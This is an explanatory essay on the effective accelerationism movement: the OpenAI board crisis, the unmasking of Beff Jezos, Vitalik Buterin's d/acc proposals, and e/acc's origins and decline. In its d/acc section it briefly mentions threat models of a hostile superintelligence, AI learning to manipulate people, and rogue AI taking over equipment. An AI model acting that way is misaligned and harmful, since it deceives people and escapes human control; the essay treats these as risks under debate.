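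OpenAI had just rehired Altman, so it had reason to welcome that finding. In *OpenAI #16*, which discusses the *New Yorker* investigation, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the inquiry was too narrow and that OpenAI never released a full report. But the directors who lost their seats gave much the same reason for firing him. In May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, and that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened anyone. Toner and OpenAI disagree about whether Altman deserved to lose his job, so their agreement about the cause is fairly strong evidence that it is accurate.

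Later accounts supplied examples. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from Keach Hagey's 2025 biography, lists several:

- Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- He did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.
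- He personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, which surprised the directors. Altman said he did not benefit from it.

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission, and several participants in the crisis testified under oath in the case. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* reproduces Sutskever's testimony from October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

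Most of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people involved. One complaint was about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review, yet he admitted he did not know whether the review had taken place. He thought inexperience had led the board to rush the dismissal.

At the trial in spring 2026, Toner spoke of a "pattern of behavior" with "no one single cause", and Altman replied that he was honest and trustworthy, according to Global News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies in trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Murati testified that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with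 OpenAI, but the jury was deciding Musk's claims, not whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

### How far the two-camp reading holds

The reading is mostly wrong about the directors' motives. They were not a faction, and no e/acc supporter had a vote. In October 2023, Toner had co-published a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety over OpenAI's. Sutskever testified that he considered this close to obviously inappropriate for a board member and had at one point supported removing her, but within weeks he voted with her to remove Altman. D'Angelo had no known ties to effective altruism, and he kept his seat after Altman returned. Altman was an odd champion for accelerationists, since he had signed a public statement that year comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

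Safety still mattered, because directors need a candid chief executive to give them the facts when they judge whether a system is safe to release. Several of the alleged deceptions were about safety reviews. McCauley testified that the board had begun to doubt its oversight just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). This fits WilmerHale's finding, because the directors did not think a particular product was dangerous but doubted that Altman would tell them if one were.

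The best evidence for the altruist reading comes from the weekend after the firing. Sutskever testified that the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea, and Toner seemed to him the most supportive of it. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. He also recalled that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

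Directors of an ordinary company could hardly say that, but OpenAI's 2018 charter put its duty to humanity first. It also promised that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to building AGI before it did. A director could have reached Toner's conclusion from the charter alone, though one who worried about extinction would probably have reached it sooner.

The vote shows how much the altruist ties could have mattered. Removing Altman required four of the six directors, so Toner and McCauley needed the votes of Sutskever and D'Angelo, and vice versa. By their own account, the four would not have fired Altman if they had trusted him, whatever they thought about extinction.

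The reading explains Altman's return even less well. The crisis endangered a deal that would have let many employees sell shares at a company valuation of more than $80 billion, and Microsoft's offer gave them another place to work. Sutskever said he signed the employees' letter to keep the company from being destroyed, so a signature is poor evidence of accelerationist beliefs. Some commentators saw this at the time. The technology journalist Kara Swisher, quoted in The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), thought the main tension was between profit and nonprofit factions. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that the nonprofit was "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism". *Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (2023), in The Gazelle, a student newspaper at New York University's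 Abu Dhabi campus, complained of a "misguided narrative".

E/acc still gained from this reading of the crisis, and its supporters could claim a victory in a dispute they had only watched. Truthdig noted that Altman's return gave the movement a burst of momentum, and that some effective altruists feared the affair would hurt their reputation as badly as the collapse of FTX had.

### The naming of Beff Jezos

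*Forbes* identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon on 1 December, ten days after OpenAI's board agreed to rehire Altman. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Emily Baker-White, 2023) began with his admirers, among them Garry Tan, who called him "brother", and Musk, who had praised his memes.

*Forbes* matched details Jezos had revealed about himself with public facts about Verdon. It also asked a forensic expert, Catalin Grigoras, to compare recordings of the two voices. Grigoras found that the speaker in one recording was 2,954,870 times more likely to be Verdon than anyone else. Such figures usually mean that a random stranger would have about one chance in three million of matching so well. If so, roughly 2,700 of the world's eight billion people would match too, but very few of them could also have been quantum computing engineers who had left Google to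 found a startup. Verdon settled the matter the next day by posting a photo of himself under his real name. *The New Atlantis* reproduces the photo.

*Forbes* justified the article by citing Jezos's growing influence. His supporters called it doxing (publishing someone's identity or private details against their will). Fortune (2023) hedged by using both "identifying" and "doxing". In his interview with Lex Fridman, summarized by TFTC, Verdon argued that pseudonyms are crucial to an efficient marketplace of ideas.

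He had a reasonable case, since people have long published political arguments under false names. Naming him also showed every other anonymous engineer in the movement that a reporter might identify them next. But he had needed secrecy most while he worked at Google, and he had left. The pseudonym also hid his financial interest in AI hardware from his audience. *Forbes* could have reported that interest without naming him, but a description precise enough to be useful would probably have identified him anyway.

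If anything, the *Forbes* article seems to have increased Verdon's reach. Roose thought it took away some of the movement's mystique without making its followers less enthusiastic, and Verdon's following grew by about a third around then. The OpenAI crisis was still in the news, so not all of the growth was due to the article. More importantly, he could now appear in public. He recorded his long interview with Fridman that month, and about a year later, Reason's *Should We Have a 'Second Amendment for AI'?* presented him under both names.

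### A columnist and a cabinet secretary

Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, spoke at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California the day after the *Forbes* article. "Effective acceleration," she said, "we can't embrace that with AI. It's too dangerous." The Free Press took this as an attack on e/acc. But she got the name slightly wrong, and added that "you can't break things" with AI, which recalls Facebook's old motto, "Move fast and break things". She may have meant a general attitude in Silicon Valley as much as the e/acc movement.

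Her department was responsible for much of Biden's October executive order on AI, so she could act on her warning. The warning was also useful to the movement, because a cabinet secretary had used something close to its name in a speech about national defense, eighteen months after four friends invented the name as a joke. Roose wrote that e/acc's supporters took Washington's warnings as a sure sign "that they had trolled the right people".

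His profile appeared in the *Times* on 10 December. He had known about e/acc for about a year and at first dismissed it as "warmed-over Ayn Rand", but changed his mind when people like Andreessen began to join its Twitter Spaces. He described the conflict between e/acc and effective altruism as just one of many "quasi-religious schisms" in San Francisco's AI scene. He also quoted Peter S. Park, an AI researcher who ran a safety advocacy group and called e/acc "a dangerous unaccountable ideology".

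### More than two camps

Many people who knew the field thought that any division into two camps left out most of it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) makes the fullest version of this argument, but about a different "false binary", between AI ethics, concerned with present harms such as bias, and AI alignment, concerned with systems that escape control. The press had mostly put both groups on the same side against e/acc. The paper mentions e/acc only as one of many further groups, along with d/acc, security professionals, regulators, open-source developers, libertarians and people outside the rich countries.

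Their main point applies to either pair. They list nine questions on which people disagree, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, and whether open models will pose a significant risk. If each question had only two answers, there would be 512 possible sets of opinions, and two camps would describe two of them. People's answers tend to go together, so far fewer than 512 sets are common. But someone can easily agree with safety researchers that AI will soon be very powerful, and still side with accelerationists in wanting open models because they fear that a few companies will control it.

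Bristow and colleagues also explain why the simplification does harm. Political scientists call the bundling of opinions into exclusive groups "sorting", and they associate it with escalating conflict. A sorted debate has fewer "surprising validators", people who agree with the other side on some point and so make it credible to their own. If Andreessen endorsed a safety rule, for example, other investors would take it more seriously than if Toner did. People who keep hearing that there are two sides may also pick one, which makes the two-sided picture more accurate than it was at first. This last risk is plausible, but Bristow and colleagues do not measure it.

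Other critics thought the press had drawn the line in the wrong place. In Truthdig, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet wide, with e/acc and effective altruism about an inch apart and AI ethics three feet away. Torres puts the first two close together because both hope to fill space with a vast technological civilization. Citation Needed argues that both movements assume that a super-powerful AI will arrive, which distracts people from underpaid labor, biased algorithms and the rights of artists. A column in Prospect raises a similar complaint about whose knowledge AI companies use to train their models, but it still introduces the OpenAI crisis as a contest between doomers and accelerationists.

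Torres's map is more useful for comparing hopes about the distant future than for comparing positions on policy. People who want the same future can still disagree about how dangerous it is to pursue. In 2023, governments were deciding whether to restrict the most powerful models, and e/acc and the AI safety field disagreed strongly on that question. AI ethicists, who wanted rules for other reasons, were often closer to the safety field than either group liked to admit.

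## How large and how organized it was, and who refused the label

By early 2024, most accounts of the AI debate mentioned e/acc, but it consisted only of memes, blog posts and a loose network of people who used the name. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the pronatalist movement, which wants people to have more children, was looking for allies and expected an organization he could work with. He told Dodds that he found no "conferences, meetings, foundations, anything like that".

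### What existed at the peak

Collins overstated this a little, because supporters did meet. Rohan Pandey, an AI research engineer, organized a gathering of about 65 people, including well-known startup founders and investors, and hundreds had gone to the nightclub party in November. The movement's founders had their newsletter and Twitter Spaces, and supporters also had a wiki and an online shop that sold hoodies printed with an exponential curve. A few enthusiasts could run all of this in their spare time, without staff or a membership list. People joined by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles.

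The wiki called Verdon "the primary leader of the leaderless movement", which was a fair description. He had influence because people read him, but he could not expel anyone or commit other supporters to a position. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés counted at least seven offshoot labels by December 2023. The supporters Dodds interviewed had quite different reasons for using the name. Pandey said building AI followed from the "thermodynamic will of the universe". Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, had no interest in this quasi-religious argument. He wanted economic growth to pay for fixing the problems that progress causes, and he worried that AI would soon take clerical jobs in countries such as Pakistan and Indonesia.

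On a podcast in February 2024, Bayeslord discussed what should come next for e/acc. The chapter list of Upstream's *Bayeslord and Nadia Asparouhova on Effective Accelerationism* (2024) includes a segment on leadership and ends with "Phase Two and Beyond". No e/acc organization is known to have resulted from the discussion.

The safety advocates in Dodds's article held positions at safety organizations. Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, and Andrew Critch ran a safety research company and had been a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Future of Life Institute gathered more than a thousand initial signatures for its letter asking for a six-month pause, and the Center for AI Safety persuaded leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to sign a statement about extinction, as The New Atlantis recounts. These efforts required people to draft the texts, find signatories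 and answer reporters, which is difficult for a scattered group of sympathizers. Nobody in e/acc had the job of doing this work or the authority to speak for the rest.

Because the movement had no formal structure, no donor could end it by going bankrupt, as Sam Bankman-Fried had ended the FTX Future Fund. But sympathizers who wanted to change a law had to work through another organization, such as Andreessen Horowitz, which lobbied under its own name.

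### How many people it had

Nobody kept a count of members, so any estimate has to come from indirect figures.

| Measure | Figure | What it indicates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey's gathering | About 65 people | Willingness to turn up in person | How many supporters lived elsewhere or were not invited |
| Nightclub party, November 2023 | Hundreds | Interest in San Francisco | How many came for Grimes or the free evening after a conference |
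| Largest Twitter Spaces | Up to 10,000 listeners | Reach | How many agreed, or stayed for long |
| Jezos's followers, December 2023 | 67,100 | The audience for one writer | How many were critics, journalists or automated accounts |
| "e/acc" in Twitter profiles | No known count | Willingness to be seen with the label | What the users believed |

A reasonable guess from these figures is that a few dozen people did most of the writing and hosting, hundreds or a few thousand took part regularly, and tens of thousands followed along. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer who helped edit an AI magazine, told Santiago Cortés that e/acc had grown from a fairly small subculture into "one with a very loud voice". It was loud partly because well-known technology figures were paying attention. Besides Andreessen and Tan, The New Atlantis names Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company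 Notion, and Ciaran Lee, a co-founder of Intercom.

Most people with the tag were not famous. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared using such labels to naming one's university in a profile, since people like to be associated with something that reflects well on them.

The best-known evidence about supporters' politics is a Twitter poll that asked effective accelerationists how they identified. Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that the answers split roughly evenly between left and right. She calls the poll informal but perhaps meaningful, because the movement was so close-knit and so much of it was online. She does not give the number of respondents. A small sample would make the result imprecise, and even a large one could be biased, because the respondents were whoever saw the poll and chose to answer, possibly including people who only wanted to see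 the result.

The poll is still some evidence against the idea that e/acc was simply a right-wing group in 2023. It doesn't show how many supporters there were, or how they voted a year later, after Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Trump. People who had joined a movement for free markets may also have used "left" in an unusual sense, such as to mean liberal views on drugs and immigration.

### Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

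Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed the most developed alternative to e/acc. In November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto and a few days after the OpenAI crisis, he published a long essay in favor of what he called "d/acc". The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential (speeding up some technologies more than others).

Buterin shared most of the optimism. He pointed out that life expectancy has risen so much over the past century that the world wars look like brief dips on the chart. He thought that delaying technology by even a decade would do enormous harm, and that American drug regulators were far too cautious. He said he sympathized with e/acc in many contexts.

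Buterin disagreed that progress goes in a good direction on its own. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damaged it. Solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research. Buterin credited people who set out to solve these problems, and explicitly not a "techno-capital machine".

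He also treated AI as a special case. He accepted that pessimists had been wrong about most earlier inventions, but argued that AI was a new kind of mind that might overtake humans, as humans overtook other apes. A nuclear war or an artificial pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild, whereas a hostile superintelligence might not. He called this speculative, but thought the argument had held up well enough over a decade to justify some worry.

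Buterin also worried about obedient AI. Dictators have always needed many people to watch, police and fight for them, and some of those people may refuse an order that a robot army would follow. He noted that OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and feared that similar AI tools would let a handful of people control a country. He distrusted proposals to put advanced AI under a single international body for the same reason.

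His readers seemed to feel the same way. Buterin ran nine small polls, on three platforms, asking whether people would rather see one group get advanced AI ten years before everyone else or see it delayed by ten years for everyone. The group was a company, a government or an international body, depending on the poll. A majority chose the delay in every poll, by at least two to one in seven of them. These samples were as self-selected as the one in the e/acc poll, but several different audiences gave the same answer, so it is less likely to be an accident of who happened to be online.

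Many accelerationists would answer that numerous competing AIs can keep one another in check. Buterin doubted that a market would maintain this balance by itself. Ethereum's developers wanted no single program to run more than half of their network, and it took deliberate pressure from people who cared about the problem to reduce the largest program's share from over 70 percent to under 45. Buterin expected superintelligent systems to be harder to balance, since the strongest might improve itself and get further ahead of the others.

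The technologies he would speed up are ones that help defenders more than attackers, without putting a central authority in charge:

| Area | Examples | How they help |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Local supplies of essentials, satellite internet | People can manage when a war or disaster cuts supply chains |
| Biological | Air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, open-source vaccines | Diseases spread less without government orders to stay home |
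| Cyber | Secure phones and browsers, zero-knowledge proofs | A person can prove, for example, that they are a citizen without revealing which one |
| Information | Prediction markets, Twitter's Community Notes | Users can judge a claim without a censor, since a note appears only if people who usually disagree approve it |

Several modest defenses can together stop an outbreak. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 that ends without compulsion because the air is already well filtered and about 60 percent of people take simple precautions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and cleaner air halves that to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then wear masks and stay home when they test positive, and this prevents 60 percent of the infections they would otherwise cause, the average falls to 0.96,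 so each round of infections is slightly smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out.

None of this would stop a superintelligence. Governments acted on the ozone layer only after scientists noticed the damage, but with superintelligence there might be no second chance. Attack may also be inherently easier than defense in some areas. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trying messages and seeing which ones work, but specifying what a well-defended mind would look like is much harder. Buterin's long-term answer, itself risky, was for humans to keep up by merging with AI, beginning with brain-computer interfaces.

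In January 2025, he wrote that the most compelling criticism had come from the AI safety community. These critics argued that if AGI was three years away and superintelligence another three, there was no time to build these defenses, and somebody also had to slow down the dangerous work. His preferred remedy was legal liability, mainly for the people who use an AI system and the companies that provide it. He also suggested holding people liable if a rogue AI takes over their equipment, which would give every owner of a server or laboratory a reason to secure it.

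If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. Every chip would accept the same signatures, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and leave another's running. Consumer devices would be exempt.

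This would be far more drastic than the six-month pause that accelerationists had mocked in 2023. Buterin had nevertheless told e/acc supporters that d/acc was a more selective subspecies of their own view. The host of 80,000 Hours, a podcast with roots in effective altruism, said Buterin's 2023 essay had won praise from people who wanted to speed up AI and from their opponents. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, thought it combined many ideas that people often consider to be in tension.

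Within a year, d/acc had the kind of organized support that Collins had failed to find at e/acc. Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, gave it a full day of talks in November 2024, and Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado alongside Buterin. Buterin could also draw on a fund that was already paying for open-source work on airborne diseases. Even so, he had no more control over his label than Verdon had over e/acc. He noted that some people who called themselves d/acc described their focus as "OFFENSE".

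### Allies who kept their own names

Other people reached some of e/acc's conclusions without using the name. The New Atlantis reports that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, traveled to Washington to argue for openness and for spreading AI's "value and power". Like Andreessen, he wanted developers to be free to share their models. But someone who supports open models because a few companies have too much power may also want the government to break up those companies or make them disclose more, and most e/acc supporters would oppose both.

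Progress studies had its own institutions, such as the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that was working with the National Science Foundation to design and test new ways of funding research. Heidi Williams, an economist at Dartmouth, led its science policy work. The project depended on public money and on officials willing to experiment, so its staff had little to gain from a label associated with contempt for regulators. Ezra Klein, one of the best-known advocates of "abundance", wanted the country to build much more but had attacked Andreessen's manifesto in print.

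Asparouhova thinks these efforts grew from the same mood as e/acc, even where they had no connection to it. She observes that e/acc had no specific proposals. A movement on Twitter could work without them, but a think tank has to name the rule it wants to change and propose a replacement.

Estimates of e/acc's size depend heavily on who is counted as a member. Including everyone in the group The Economist called "boomers" would make the movement very large, but many of them had reached their views independently of e/acc, and some disliked it.

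### What became of the label

By 2026, people who had followed e/acc online were writing about it in the past tense and said they rarely saw the name any more. A monthly count of Twitter profiles with the tag would date the decline more reliably than these impressions, but nobody seems to have published one.

Benjamin Noys, the critic who popularized the word "accelerationism", writes in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that fewer and fewer people claim the position in debates. He means the whole tradition and treats e/acc as a recent revival of it among corporate leaders, so his essay is weak evidence that e/acc itself was fading. He also suggests a flattering explanation that its supporters could use, that a movement may fade because it has succeeded. The Italian Futurists expected the forces they had unleashed to make them obsolete, and the French radical Guy Debord thought an avant-garde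 should disappear once it had done its work.

Verdon, at least, was still arguing for e/acc in 2026, when he debated Buterin for more than an hour and a half on the a16z crypto show, a podcast run by Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency arm. *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents the debate as e/acc against d/acc. The firm's main podcast, The a16z Show, rebroadcast it as *Who Controls AI Acceleration*, which left both labels out of the title, and the summary introduced Verdon only as the head of Extropic.

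That July, the physicist Steve Hsu released an interview with Verdon on his podcast, Manifold. They had recorded it in Berkeley at a venue popular with rationalists, where Verdon said he had come to debate "doomers" in person. He repeated familiar arguments, including the value of variance and the warning to "accelerate or die". He also argued that people who dwell on catastrophe make it more likely, for instance by training models to hack in order to study the danger. Such accidents are possible, but the same reasoning would be an argument against crash-testing cars.

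Verdon said he had once wanted pure decentralization but now thought some balance with central control was necessary. He could imagine a little regulation from the top, like the Federal Reserve setting a single interest rate, though he opposed every current proposal and preferred no rules until people understood the technology better. He most feared a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest, which is close to Buterin's fear. They still disagreed about a pause. Verdon said that China and the United States would secretly break any agreement to stop. Buterin's chips are meant to make such cheating harder, but they would also give three organizations a switch for most of the world's computing power, which Verdon would presumably consider worse than the cheating.

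Verdon told Manifold that he had aimed to prevent the over-regulation of AI. "And we won, right?" he said. "At least for now." He thought the Trump administration had been more or less fair on AI, but added that the pendulum might be swinging back.

He was partly right about the outcome. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, but within months of the interview the heads of the largest laboratories were asking for slower development. E/acc's contribution to the victory is harder to judge. Trump and his donors had their own reasons to oppose regulation, including competition with China and the profits of AI companies. The movement may have made their position more respectable among engineers, but nobody has measured that effect.

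Winning alone is not a good explanation for why supporters dropped the label, because some of them should then have taken it up again when restrictions became a serious prospect in 2026. Opposition to the restrictions instead came mainly from the White House and from well-funded committees such as Leading the Future, which used other names. Failure is not a good explanation either, since few failed movements see a president adopt their main demand. Hardly any of the officials and donors who opposed AI rules used the doctrine's arguments from thermodynamics, however, so in that respect the doctrine did fail.

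The label probably faded mostly because people could drop it as easily as they had adopted it. In 2022, enthusiasm for AI set people apart, and they used the label to show it. Once millions of people used chatbots at work, the label no longer distinguished anyone. By then Verdon described Beff Jezos as an "instrumental character" he had created to get attention, and said he was looking for a synthesis with his opponents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has kept its field going since 2005, through long periods when few people were interested, partly because it had employees to continue the work. E/acc had no employees, and its best-known founder had a chip company to run.

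## Whether it formed mainly in reaction to safety advocacy

Much of the evidence that e/acc began as a reaction to AI safety advocacy comes from its founders. In the March 2023 Space with Andreessen, someone asked how it had started. Jezos recalled that he and his friends "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and "bonded over that", according to a transcript on diyhpl.us. They then chose a name to troll the effective altruists.

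The texts of 2022 support him. Swarthy's first newsletter explained that e/acc was not effective altruism, and the next morning Jezos defined it as a revolt of machine learning engineers against AI's would-be gatekeepers. The *Notes* on the beff newsletter that July contrast the movement with "anti-AGI factions of EA" and include a list of replies to "AGI alarmists". The founders introduce the list as "some more counter-points", so they apparently meant the preceding physics and economics as arguments against the same people. On this reading, e/acc was a counter-movement from its first day, because its founders united against an opponent, named themselves after it and wrote their main text against it.

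### The paper that alarmed Bayeslord

Bayeslord traced his own alarm to Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would mean at least 7,700 destroyed cities in a world of 7.7 billion people.

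Since punishment would not deter these people, the police would have to catch every one of them before they acted. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software screens the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that watching everyone on Earth, at $140 per person a year, would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Some countries might refuse to take part, so the plan also requires a global authority strong enough to compel them.

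Bayeslord told the Space that Bostrom's "recommendation" was a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government. This overstates the paper. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, says his argument cannot settle policy by itself, and warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology could permanently end political progress. But a reader who feared surveillance had some grounds for alarm, because Bostrom calls the protection they would offer "a considerable reason" for creating such surveillance and governance, and he included worldwide real-time surveillance in a summary for policymakers.

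The paper is weaker evidence that the movement was reacting to AI safety in particular. Bostrom's main examples are bombs, germs and pollution, and he discusses AI largely as a surveillance tool. The paper alarmed Bayeslord because of its way of reasoning about existential risk, which many AI safety advocates shared.

A paper from 2019 also can't explain by itself why e/acc began in 2022. Bayeslord said COVID had made Bostrom's scenario seem more realistic, and that people like Sam Bankman-Fried were then gaining power and pushing politics in a certain direction. But he dated the conversation about this to January, apparently of 2022. The FTX Future Fund launched at the end of February, and most of the spending on Carrick Flynn's campaign came after that. Bankman-Fried had already given about $5 million to help elect Joe Biden in 2020, so Bayeslord may have remembered correctly, or he may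 have moved later events into an earlier conversation. By the time he told the story, FTX had collapsed and Bankman-Fried was awaiting trial, which made him easy to blame.

The *Notes* mention neither man, but they argue that even a "CCP-style panopticon" (Chinese Communist Party) would not let officials steer a society successfully. That fits Bayeslord's account, though many people who have never read Bostrom also call Chinese surveillance a panopticon.

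### How far to trust the founders

Jezos gave several origins for e/acc in that conversation. Besides the mockery of effective altruists, he mentioned his own escape from nihilism, his wish to encourage depressed friends ("That's how e/acc started") and a revolt by engineers at big technology companies against bureaucracy. Nobody asked him which had mattered most.

Andreessen and Masad agreed with Verdon, and most of his later interviewers were friendly too, so they had little reason to press him. The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, who hosted Verdon, writes in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon started e/acc as a "cultural counterforce" to the degrowth and doomer movements. That phrase sums up the reaction thesis, but it is Lonsdale's own, and he adds that the movement "resonates with us".

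Activists also have a reason to exaggerate their opponents' importance, because a threat brings in supporters. Staggenborg recounts that after the Supreme Court issued a mixed ruling on abortion in 1992, both sides eagerly declared that they had lost. Jezos may have had a similar reason to insist that his opponents had far more power than he did. On the other hand, "we decided to troll them" is an unflattering origin for a philosophy, which makes it more believable, since people who invent origin stories usually invent flattering ones.

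The texts from 2022, which do not depend on anyone's memory, confirm the hostility but also show that it was limited. The *Notes* make about 36 points, and the first ten, on physics, evolution and capitalism, mention no opponent. Only eight points in total, a little over a fifth, are explicitly directed at effective altruists or AGI alarmists. Another half dozen criticize central control in general.

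The founders' replies to the alarmists also suggest that they did not know their opponents' work well. In several replies, they argue against keeping humanity in its present form forever, which prominent effective altruists did not want either. Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, wrote that preserving humanity as it is might squander its potential, and Bostrom thought that permanently ruling out a transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Émile Torres quotes both in Truthdig. The founders never address the safety field's main worry, unintended goals, in their replies. They seem to have reacted more to how safety advocates behaved on Twitter than to their research.

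### Grievances older than the quarrel

The story about frustrated engineers fits what Jezos has said about his own life. The New Atlantis reports that he left a big technology company after three years, sold his car, moved in with his parents, and eventually took out a personal loan to start a company and filled his home with $100,000 of graphics processors. He complained that large companies select for people who want status rather than builders. He also thought many of their engineers had come to hate themselves because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", and he wanted an ideology in which they were the heroes.

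This explains why engineers might want a movement, but not why they would name it after effective altruism, which had little to do with promotions at Google. Jezos connected the two through what he called the "hallmonitor complex", meaning everyone who he thought wanted to control other people's lives. He included both managers who blocked projects and philosophers who wanted to restrict AI. Safety advocates were therefore one target among several, though the movement's name was a parody of effective altruism in particular.

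Nadia Asparouhova makes the fullest case that e/acc had a different cause. In her New Atlantis essay, she grants that AI safety and effective altruism are among its chief adversaries, but argues that opposition to them does not explain its popularity among technologists who do not work on AI. She points instead to the public's turn against technology companies after the 2016 presidential election. Tech workers who were used to admiration now faced hard questions from friends and family about their employers, and in her account e/acc relieved the shame that remained.

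The backlash was more than five years old by May 2022, so it may explain why e/acc found an audience but not why it started then. Since 2019, progress studies had also offered discouraged technologists a more hopeful story that didn't depend on opposing anyone.

Asparouhova also comes closer to the reaction thesis than her argument first suggests. She observes that technologists have usually defended their right to build. Open-source programmers refused liability for how people used their code, and cryptographers fought export rules that treated theirs as munitions. With AI, some technologists were asking for restraint before the harm was clear, and she says effective accelerationists were reacting to this odd behavior. Her account therefore makes safety advocacy a cause of the movement, but her main examples are the open letters of 2023, so this part of her argument applies to people who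 joined e/acc later, not to its founders.

The dates also pose a problem for stagnation as an explanation. Stagnation had worried Andreessen for years, and Jezos called the lack of progress in theoretical physics since the 1970s "heartbreaking", but AI was advancing quickly in 2022. People motivated by fear of stagnation might have been angriest at safety advocates, who wanted to slow down the one field that was clearly moving.

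Molly White, who writes Citation Needed, suspects a simpler motive. She considers both e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" over Silicon Valley's usual impulses, and notes that the philosophies popular there tend to endorse whatever makes their followers rich. She thinks Andreessen wants to return to the years when the public revered founders. By 2023 his industry's workers were organizing, his firm's cryptocurrency investments had hurt its reputation, and legislators regretted having left technology companies alone.

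White's explanation fits 2023 better than 2022, because a joke with 27 likes was not going to make anyone money. Verdon founded his chip company in 2022, so he may have had a commercial motive from the start, but he did not need a feud with effective altruists to run a chip company.

### A quarrel inside one family

Torres doubts that e/acc and effective altruism are really opposites. With Timnit Gebru, Torres groups them among a set of overlapping beliefs under the acronym TESCREAL:

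| Letter | Belief | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve or replace the human body |
| E | Extropianism | A libertarian form of transhumanism |
| S | Singularitarianism | Technology will speed up until it breaks history in two |
| C | Cosmism | Humans will merge with machines, spread through space and redesign galaxies |
| R | Rationalism | The outlook of the LessWrong community |
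| EA | Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can |
| L | Longtermism | What matters most is how our actions affect the far future |

In Truthdig, Torres calls the argument between e/acc and longtermists a "family dispute". Both groups want civilization to climb the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they use the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. Ord suggested adding a level for the whole universe. William MacAskill wrote that if future people live well enough, a civilization twice as large is twice as good. He also feared technological stagnation, as Verdon did. Verdon has said the two movements "align on quite a few things", and he named his company Extropic, using a word the Extropians had made popular.

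Some safety advocates have also noted the resemblance. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc" about everything except building human-level AI. When someone on Twitter asked whether there was an e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the term for that was "doomer".

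Torres concedes that Verdon differs from longtermists in some ways. Verdon puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at or near zero, and he aims to increase a civilization's energy use, while longtermists aim to increase the total amount of good.

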